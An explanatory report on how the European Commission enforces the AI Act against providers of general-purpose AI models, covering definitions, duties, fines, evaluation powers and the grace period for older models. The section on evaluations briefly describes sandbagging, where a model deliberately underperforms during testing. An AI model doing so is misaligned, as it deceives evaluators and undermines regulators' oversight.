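# EU enforcement against general-purpose AI model providers: timing, leverage and the choice to comply or wait

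## The rules for general-purpose AI models and the dates on which they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or programs that help run border controls. A separate part, Chapter V, covers the large models that many of these products run on, and the companies that make those models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to investigate and fine those companies.

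The duties for AI systems rise with the risk. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives examples. Software that detects employees' emotions at work is illegal, except for medical and safety uses. Software for border control or law enforcement can count as high-risk and must then meet specific requirements. A chatbot must tell people that they are not talking to a human. All other systems can go on sale without any requirement under the Act, and the Commission estimated when it prepared its proposal that these made up 85% of all systems. The rules for models work differently because nobody can know in advance what a general model will end up doing.

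### Models and systems

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It becomes a system once a company adds other components, such as a user interface. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models. An app through which people talk to one of these models is a system. There is no separate category for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also a system, so the European Commission applies both the rules for models and the rules for systems to it.

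Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. This definition has no numerical threshold, which leaves developers room to dispute whether it covers their models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore added a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total used in training is the model's training compute. The Commission chose this measure because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that a company can estimate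 fairly easily. The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on a large body of data.

The rule of thumb has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess falls outside the definition even at 10^24 operations, while a model below the compute threshold counts if it is broadly capable. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

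They also define when the Commission treats two versions as the same model. A model starts with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities. Anything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A version with a new name can therefore still count as an old model, which matters a good deal for the dates below.

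Providers of some general-purpose models have extra duties because their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This is a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, August 2026) lists such risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

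A model usually enters this class by having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the large training run starts. The Commission can also put a model in the class by its own decision, even below the threshold, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

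A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. The provider cannot rely on good safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model still poses the risks that its safeguards are meant to reduce. Which models count as "most advanced" changes as the technology does, and the Commission can adjust the threshold accordingly.

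### Who is a provider, and why location does not matter

The duties fall on the provider. A provider is a company, person or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether it charges for the model or gives it away. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The date on which this happens determines which timetable the model follows.

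The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines placing a model on the market broadly. The definition includes offering a model through a programming interface, as a download or as a cloud service, and building it into an app. It can also include a model that a company uses only internally, if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. It excludes research and testing before release. A business that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute, and then it has to document only its own changes. Most companies that fine-tune a model for their customers therefore stay outside Chapter V.

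Under Article 2, the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American or Chinese developer has the same duties as a French one as soon as it offers a model in the EU, but no duties under Chapter V for a model it keeps out of the EU. Before entering the market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the Act, the representative must check that the provider has drawn up its documentation and met its duties, and must keep the documentation available for ten years. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

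### What providers must do

Article 53, which the Commission reproduces on its European Commission's *Article 53* page, sets out four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- Draw up technical documentation and keep it current, covering how the company trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
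- Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the works whose owners have reserved their rights.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the training summary has to be public. Customers get the information meant for them, and the technical file stays with the provider until an authority asks for it. Outsiders can check little directly, so how well providers comply depends heavily on how often the Commission asks for the file.

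Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the two documentation duties and from the duty to appoint a representative. The European Commission interprets "free" strictly, so a company that makes money from the model does not qualify. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory for open models, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

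Article 55 adds four duties for providers of those models. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from developing, releasing or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Commission interprets these duties as lasting for the whole life of the model.

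These rules do not specify in detail what counts as a sufficient evaluation or an adequate mitigation. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of that detail. A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance or show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### Who enforces the rules

Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Article 88, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives it "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V" and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity; under the Act's definitions, references to the Office are references to the Commission. When the AI Office investigates a provider, it therefore acts as part of the EU's executive, not as an independent regulator, and the Commission formally imposes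 any fine. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162* page, enforcement is centralised to make best use of "centralised Union expertise". Twenty-seven national authorities would find that expertise hard to match.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. Each member state has a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Member states have been slow to set these bodies up. They had to name their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin found only eight of the 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. These delays matter less for a model provider than they would under the EU's data protection law, which national authorities mainly enforce.

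Under the arrangements that the European Commission described on 3 August 2026, the AI Office supervises some AI systems as well as models. It enforces the rules on transparency and prohibited practices for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model therefore deals with the AI Office for both the model and the chatbot. National authorities supervise the other systems, except those of the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. A national authority that needs help with a model can ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider.

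### The dates

Three dates matter for general-purpose models, each a year apart.

| Date | What providers must do | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Comply with Chapter V for every model placed on the market from this day on | Talk to providers and receive their notifications, but not use its enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2026 | The same duties continue | Investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines |
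| 2 August 2027 | Comply for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 as well | Enforce the duties for these older models too |

In the year between the first two dates, the duties were legally binding, but the Commission could not yet fine providers for breaching them. The grace period up to August 2027 applies only to older models. A model that reached the EU market on 1 August 2025 has two years to comply, while one that arrived a day later had to comply at once.

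The gap between duties and fines comes from Article 113, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives in its current form. The general rule is that the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but one exception brings forward Chapter V, which contains the duties of model providers, and Chapter XII, which contains the penalties, to 2 August 2025. That exception leaves out Article 101, under which the Commission fines model providers. The Commission's powers to investigate them are in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions, so those powers also apply from 2 August 2026.

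So the legislators delayed the fines explicitly and the investigative powers by leaving them off the list. They did this from the beginning, since the 2024 wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* already contains the exception for Article 101. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for models.

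Article 113 gives no reason for the extra year, but the Commission and providers used it to prepare. According to the Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent the year receiving information from providers, discussing with them how they assess and reduce risks, and building the staff structures it would need for formal enforcement. The Commission also calls such talks its "first tool of choice" after August 2026, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough.

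During the first year, a provider could break the rules without risking a fine from the Commission. Since then it has faced fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, though the Commission prefers to talk first. A provider whose model is old enough can still wait until August 2027 to comply. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Whether they do depends on the Commission's leverage, meaning its ability to change what a provider does through the burdens it can credibly impose or spare. Given these dates and the Commission's promises about how it will use its powers, what is it in a provider's interest to do?

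## What the Commission can demand, order and fine since August 2026

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission demand information, test a model, and order a provider to change or withdraw it. Article 101 lets it impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The Commission therefore had its powers for eight days before the detailed rules for using them took effect.

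### Requests for information

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks, called technical compliance dialogues, in which an unhelpful answer is not in itself a ground for a fine. It can also use a request for information under Article 91 to demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with anything else it needs to assess compliance. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's edition of the Act, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for anything they get wrong or leave out.

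The Commission can send a request on its own initiative or after a complaint from a company that builds on the model. It can also act on advice from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The panel can ask the Commission to send a request to a particular provider, or send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

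Articles 91 to 93 do not allow the Commission to search a provider's offices. The Commission relies largely on information the provider hands over, so enforcement depends heavily on the penalties for withholding or distorting it.

### Evaluations and access to the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, without having to request information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

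The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which software normally uses a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation specifies what this can mean:

- access to the source code and to the model's weights, which are its trained parameters
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
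- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while interacting with the model
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The list is open-ended, but the access must suit the objectives of the evaluation. The Commission must set out the means, conditions and time limit in a decision, and can specify how fast the connection must be. The provider may not impose technical constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

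Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explained on behalf of the Future of Life Institute why API access may not be enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and warned that its own test setup was not robust to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Evaluators who see only the model's answers may miss this. Uuk also asked for the regulation to explicitly include access to versions of a model without safeguards, which show what the model can do when nothing restricts it. The final text does not mention such versions, though its open-ended list could cover them.

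The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose them through a public call, from the scientific panel or through procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise about an expert's independence.

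### Structured dialogue and required measures

Before it requests information, access or a measure, the AI Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue. The dialogue is optional, but unlike a technical compliance dialogue, it is written into the Act and can have legal consequences. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that it broke the rules. If the provider later breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

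Article 93 describes the measures themselves as requests. Since ignoring one is a ground for a fine, they are orders in practice. The Commission can require a provider to:

- comply with Article 53, which contains the duties for all general-purpose models, or Article 54, which covers the representative in the EU
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk"
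- restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

This list omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can still fine a provider that neglects its risk assessment, because Article 101 covers all the relevant provisions of the Act. But to order a specific safety improvement, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model first and find a serious concern. The Act does not set this condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Under the Act's wording, the Commission can therefore order a withdrawal with fewer formal steps than a new safeguard, though it would struggle to defend a withdrawal in court as a proportionate response to a minor breach.

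The implementing regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order a provider to act, or keep a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning evidence that at first sight points to an infringement. Uuk supported this power but called it arbitrary to limit its use to the period before proceedings open, since investigations of complex models are likely to take a long time. The final text keeps that limit, so once proceedings are open, the Commission would have to rely on its ordinary power to restrict or withdraw a model.

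### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider "intentionally or negligently" did one of the following:

- "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation"
- "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information", or supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information"
- "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93"
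- "failed to make available to the Commission access" to a model for an evaluation.

To impose a fine, the Commission therefore has to show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. This should be easy where a provider has ignored a clear deadline or published no training summary. It will be harder where the duty is vague, as with the requirement to evaluate a model by state-of-the-art methods.

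The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% maximum therefore applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.3 million | €15 million | 150% |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | 5% |
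| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | 3% |

The maximum fine is therefore largest, relative to company size, for small providers. Article 99, which covers penalties for most other companies under the Act, caps fines for small and medium-sized firms at the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up would have to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

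For large companies, the ceiling of 3% of turnover is lower than in some other EU laws. Christoph puts the maximum at 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation and 6% under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Still, 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Article 101 sets one maximum fine for all four grounds, including refusing information or access. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum for refusal, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures come from Article 99, where they apply to companies that mislead national authorities. A lower maximum would give a provider with a serious breach to hide a reason to refuse access and pay the smaller fine. Under Article 101, the fine for refusing can be as large as the fine for the breach, and the Commission can impose it without proving the breach.

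The fine can be far below the ceiling. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate and appropriate. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made during a structured dialogue or in a code of practice. Article 99, which covers fines on other companies, lists further factors, such as cooperation with the authorities and steps to limit the harm. Article 101 does not list these, but the Commission could probably consider them when it decides what is proportionate. The Court of Justice can review every fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

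### How a case leads to a fine

Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must open proceedings and then send the provider its preliminary findings. It can use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before opening proceedings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply to the findings in writing, and the Commission can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, in a font of at least 12 points. Annexes that contain only evidence don't count towards the limit if their number and length are proportionate.

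After receiving the preliminary findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets every document cited in the findings, with other companies' business secrets blacked out. The rest of the file is normally open only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance. They see the documents unredacted but may not pass the contents on to their client. This lets the defence check the evidence without giving one AI company access to another's secrets. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional cases, and it does not disclose its internal papers.

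If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a decision. It can reopen the case later, for example if it relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish its evaluations or its decisions on model providers, although Uuk had asked for them to be published at least in summary form. A provider may therefore be able to settle a case with little publicity.

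The Commission has five years from the date of an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years start only when it ends. The period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step for its investigation, including when it requests information or access to a model, invites a provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. The total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case is before the Court of Justice. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. A provider that the AI Office is actively investigating is therefore unlikely to avoid a fine through delay alone.

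### What the industry objected to

The Commission published a draft of these rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. CCIA Europe, the European branch of a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, made some of the most detailed objections in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the draft's wording, so readers can see what changed.

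| Subject | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reply to findings | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft |
| Length of the reply | A waiver of the 50-page limit for complex cases | No waiver |
| Access to models | API access as the preferred method, and model access only as a last resort | No order of preference, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
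| Logging | No power to switch it off | The power remains, but "disable and remove" is now "disable" |
| Outside experts | A formal right to object | Providers can submit reasoned observations |
| Real-time data sharing | Consultation with the provider about the method | The Commission may invite proposals |
| Interim measures | Deletion, or at least a right to be heard and proof of a "direct and immediate" risk | Neither |
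| Reopening a closed case | Only for significant new evidence | "At any time" is gone, but the list of reasons is still open-ended |
| Limitation period | A closed list of interruptions that pause the period | Any investigative step restarts it |

The Commission kept almost all of its powers and made only modest concessions on procedure. For example, a provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert for failing to meet the criteria only if the provider proves the failure "manifestly and unequivocally".

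Two of CCIA Europe's objections could come up again in court. The first is that companies use logs to detect intruders, so a provider that switches logging off on the Commission's orders may weaken the protection against cyberattack that Article 55 requires. The final text reduces this problem by limiting the Commission's power to order this to what is necessary for the evaluation. But the Commission has not adopted CCIA Europe's alternative, a controlled test environment where logging stays on.

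The other, more fundamental objection is that an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add powers to it. CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act and the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, so the Commission had no authority to extend them to models. The Commission could reply that an interim order is an urgent use of Article 93, which already lets it restrict a model's availability where "necessary and appropriate". But the two articles that authorise the implementing regulation mention only arrangements for evaluations, and arrangements and safeguards for fining proceedings, and a new way to keep a model off the market is hard to fit under either.

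The legal basis also affects whether the Commission can fine a provider for disobeying an interim order. Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. If an interim order does not count as an Article 93 measure, the Commission could fine the provider only for the underlying infringement. CCIA Europe's complaint about the missing right to be heard seems weaker, because Article 94 of the Act already gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation.

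### Daily penalties

The Commission probably cannot impose "periodic penalty payments" on model providers, although the implementing regulation mentions them several times in its limitation rules. A company owes these payments for each day it fails to comply, and regulators use them to make delay expensive.

The first sentence of Article 101 authorises only fines. Periodic penalty payments appear once, in a later sentence about setting "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The Act does not specify what conduct by a model provider could trigger such a payment, how the Commission would impose it or how high it could be. Uuk noticed this gap in the draft, contrasted it with the explicit rules in the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, and asked the Commission to fill it, but the gap remains in the final text.

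The clause in Article 101 that lets the Court of Justice review fines also does not mention daily payments. When the legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they created explicit daily penalties for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, with a list of grounds, a ceiling and review by the Court, but they did not do the same for models. EU law also requires penalties to have a clear legal basis, a principle of legality that a case summary on the legal database Lexploria describes as a corollary of legal certainty. A single passing reference to daily payments in Article 101 is unlikely to meet that standard, and an implementing regulation cannot create the power to impose them.

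As a result, a model provider that ignores an order does not automatically owe more each day. The Commission can treat a longer infringement as more serious when it sets the fine, but the provider pays nothing until the Commission completes a case.

### Breaches from the first year without fines

The Act does not specify whether the Commission can now fine providers for breaches between August 2025 and August 2026, when the providers' duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. This probably depends on whether the breach had ended by August 2026.

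Suppose a provider released a model in September 2025 without publishing a training summary, and withdrew it in March 2026. The five-year limitation period started in March 2026, so the limitation rule alone would allow a fine until March 2031. But that rule only sets a deadline for using the power to fine. The power comes from Article 101, which did not yet apply when the breach took place.

EU courts are generally reluctant to apply new rules to the past. In *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a new rule applies to the future effects of existing situations but not to situations that have "become definitive under the old law", unless special provisions determine otherwise. The Court took a similar approach to the Rome II Regulation, which determines which country's law governs certain claims for damages. According to a summary on the legal database InterLex,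 that regulation covers only damaging events after its date of application, regardless of when someone brings a claim. If the same reasoning holds for Article 101, the Commission cannot fine a provider for an old breach by opening the case later.

The closest comparison is a worldwide cartel involving Toshiba that ran from 1988 to 11 May 2004, ten days after the Czech Republic joined the EU. Agence Europe's *On dividing up competencies in competition matters* (2012) reported that the Court ruled that the Commission could not punish the cartel's pre-accession effects on Czech territory, even though the cartel continued after accession. According to the law firm MLGTS, this is because the EU's substantive competition rules cannot apply retroactively, whether that would help or harm the companies.

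The comparison is imperfect because EU competition law did not apply in the Czech Republic at all before accession, whereas the AI Act's duties already bound model providers in the first year. The Commission could argue that it is not punishing anyone for conduct that was lawful at the time. It could add that the EU published Article 101 in July 2024, so every provider knew that fines were coming, and that the extra year was meant only to give the AI Office time to prepare.

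A provider is probably safe from a fine for a breach that ended before 2 August 2026, though only the Court of Justice can settle the point. The ban on retroactive penalties arguably requires both the duty and the penalty to have applied at the time of the breach, and the legislators expressly left Article 101, which provides for the fines, out of the rules that applied early.

If the provider in the example had instead kept its model on the market past that date and still had no training summary in December 2026, the Commission could fine it for the months since August. The limitation period would not have started. The provider could dispute only how much of the breach counts. By 1 December the breach would have lasted about fifteen months, but Article 101 would have applied for only the last four. The Toshiba judgment suggests that the Commission should count only those four when it sets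 the fine. It could still use the earlier months as evidence that the provider knew about the problem and did nothing, which helps to prove intent or negligence.

Many of the duties, such as keeping documentation current and assessing systemic risks, are continuing, so a breach lasts until the provider remedies it or the duty ceases to apply. Providers are more likely to escape fines for isolated failures during the first year, such as reporting a serious incident several weeks late in early 2026. Those that adhered to the Code of Practice have a further defence, because the European Commission promised to treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not fully implemented it in the first year.

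The Commission can probably still investigate an old breach even where it cannot fine the provider for it. EU courts usually apply new procedural rules immediately, and information about how a company tested a model in 2025 may be necessary to judge whether the company complies today. If a provider intentionally or negligently gives a misleading answer to a request for such information, it commits a new infringement, for which the Commission can fine it up to the full 3%.

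## The grace period to August 2027 for models already on the market

These powers matter little for a model whose provider does not have to comply yet. Under Article 111(3), in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must "take the necessary steps in order to comply" with their obligations by 2 August 2027.

The grace period applies to individual models rather than to providers. A provider that released one model in June 2025 and another in October has until August 2027 to comply for the June model, but had to comply for the October model from the day it came out.

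Whether a model gets the grace period depends only on its EU release date. A model that went on sale in the United States in June 2025 and in Europe in September does not qualify, unless a customer launched a product containing it in the EU before August. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, launching such a product also places the model on the EU market. The original developer is then the provider, unless it has clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU.

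### What providers must do before the deadline

The phrase "take the necessary steps" may only set a deadline, so that a provider has no duty for an old model until 2 August 2027, or it may require the provider to start preparing before then and to show progress if the AI Office asks.

The Commission's FAQ page supports the first reading. It states that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models, as did the October 2025 version. The law firm DAC Beachcroft also dates the enforceable duties for existing models to August 2027. The fourth paragraph of Article 111 also supports this reading. It uses the disputed phrase for the separate duty to mark AI-made content, which gave providers of older systems only the four months from August to 2 December 2026. That is too short to expect a programme of intermediate steps, so the phrase looks like the drafters' usual way of setting a deadline.

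The argument for a duty to prepare is based on the Act's wording. For most older high-risk systems, Article 111(2) makes the Act apply "only if" their design changes significantly. Article 111(3) has no such condition and directs providers to act. The chapter containing their duties has also applied since August 2025.

The Commission will probably follow the first reading. It would struggle to fine a provider for doing nothing in 2026 after publishing an FAQ that dates the duties to August 2027, and neither the Act nor the guidelines set any earlier milestones. The second reading could still matter if a provider made later compliance impossible, for example by deleting its training records in 2026. The second reading would also give the Commission firmer grounds for requesting information about the provider's preparations.

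On both readings, the work must be finished by 2 August 2027. A provider that starts on that day is already late.

### When an updated model is still the same model

Providers update their models constantly, so the value of the grace period depends on how much they can change without losing it. The Commission treats everything that a provider builds on one large pre-training run as one model. In its guidelines, it applies the same idea to Article 111(3), which it reads as covering older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". The grace period may therefore still apply to a "release" happening now, according to the Commission's FAQ page.

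The AI Office first considered a stricter rule. Its April 2025 draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), would have counted a provider's own model as a distinct model if the provider modified it heavily enough. For the general duties, the modification had to use more than about 3 × 10^21 operations, a third of the draft's threshold for a general-purpose model. For the safety duties, it also had to change the systemic risk significantly, which the draft presumed if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 operations.

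The final guidelines dropped these limits for the original provider. The FAQ page explains that providers often make small changes after release, and sometimes larger ones that they market as a new model, and that a good boundary between the two is currently hard to draw. The Commission therefore chose the broad definition "for now", to give companies legal certainty.

A court might find that a company's changes to its own model can create a new model. Recital 97 of the Act mentions that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", and does not limit this to changes by other companies. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, also allows an overhauled product to count as a new one. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models use the Blue Guide to decide when another company becomes a provider, but the same reasoning could apply to the company that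 made the model.

Article 111(2) gives good reason to think that the legislators did not want updates to end the grace period for models. They included a clause on significant changes for high-risk systems there but left it out of the next paragraph, which covers models. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) called the guidelines' answers partial and advised businesses to weigh all the available guidance. The Commission has since made its own position fairly clear in the FAQ.

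If another company modifies the model, the test is instead whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is a rule of thumb for when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other model.

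The two tests can give opposite results for the same work. Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and released it in early 2025, and someone adds another 1.2 × 10^25 operations of training in 2026. If the original company does the extra training, it still has the same model and can wait until August 2027 to comply. If another company does it, that company exceeds the limit of 10^25 operations and becomes a provider with immediate duties. An unrelated company therefore has a reason to do such training on the original provider's behalf, because the guidelines then treat the work as the provider's own.

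### The rule in five cases

| Case | Status under the Commission's guidelines | When the provider must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Old model left unchanged | Same model | By 2 August 2027 |
| Old base model that its provider retrains for new skills in 2026 | Same model | By 2 August 2027 |
| New large pre-training run sold under an old name | New model | From release |
| Old open-weight model modified by another company | The modifier becomes a provider only after a significant change | Original provider: by 2 August 2027. Modifier, if it counts as a provider: from release |
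| Model used internally before August 2025 and released later | Depends on what the company used it for | By 2 August 2027 if the internal use counted as placing on the market, otherwise from release |

#### An old model left unchanged

An unchanged model is difficult to document because its training run may have taken place years before the deadline. The guidelines do not require a provider to retrain an older model, or make it "unlearn" particular data, if this is impossible for actions already taken, if some information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify such problems in its copyright policy and its public training summary. Clifford Chance found similar leeway in the notice accompanying the Commission's template for the summary.

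This leeway covers the training data, but the guidelines offer nothing comparable for safety testing, incident reporting or cybersecurity. In August 2027, the provider of an old model with systemic risk may therefore be able to leave part of its training summary incomplete, but it must still have evaluated the model and secured it against attack.

Copyright holders have more to lose. They cannot easily tell whether a provider has lost its records or does not want to publish them. A provider that threw records away after August 2025, when it already knew about the deadline, should find it harder to justify not having them.

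#### An old base model with new skills

The Commission's broad definition has its most doubtful effect when a provider retrains an old base model. A provider could take a base model from 2024, train it in 2026 to write software or carry out long tasks on its own, and sell it under a new name. The new skills might create risks that the original model did not pose, yet the provider would not have to assess those risks under Article 55 until August 2027.

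During the grace period, the Commission can still evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, because Article 111(3) postpones the provider's obligations but not the Commission's powers. The provider could argue, however, that giving access to the model is itself one of the postponed obligations, and the Act does not settle whether it is.

The guidelines tell providers to monitor training compute throughout a model's life, since later training can push a model that started below the systemic-risk threshold past 10^25 operations. They also do not specify whether the provider of an older model that crosses the threshold in 2026 has until August 2027 to comply. The phrase "throughout their entire lifecycle" suggests that it does.

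The provider will have fewer excuses about its data in this case because, even if it has lost track of what it collected in 2023, it can hardly claim to have lost track of material it chose in 2026.

#### A new training run under an old name

A provider cannot extend the grace period by giving a new model an old name. If it does a new large pre-training run, the result is a new model, and the provider must comply from the day of release, even if customers see only a minor update.

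It is less clear what counts as a new run. If a provider continues training its old model on a very large amount of new data, it could call this further development of that model, while the Commission could call it a new pre-training run. The same problem arises with distillation, in which a developer trains one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The guidelines list distillation as one reason why it is hard to define where a model begins and ends, but they do not specify whether a distilled model counts as being as old as the model whose outputs it was trained on.

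Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a release is a new model, because providers rarely publish which pre-training run a product comes from. According to the FAQ page, making that determination may require non-public technical details.

#### An old open-weight model in other hands

A company that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) stays outside Chapter V, and the original provider keeps its grace period.

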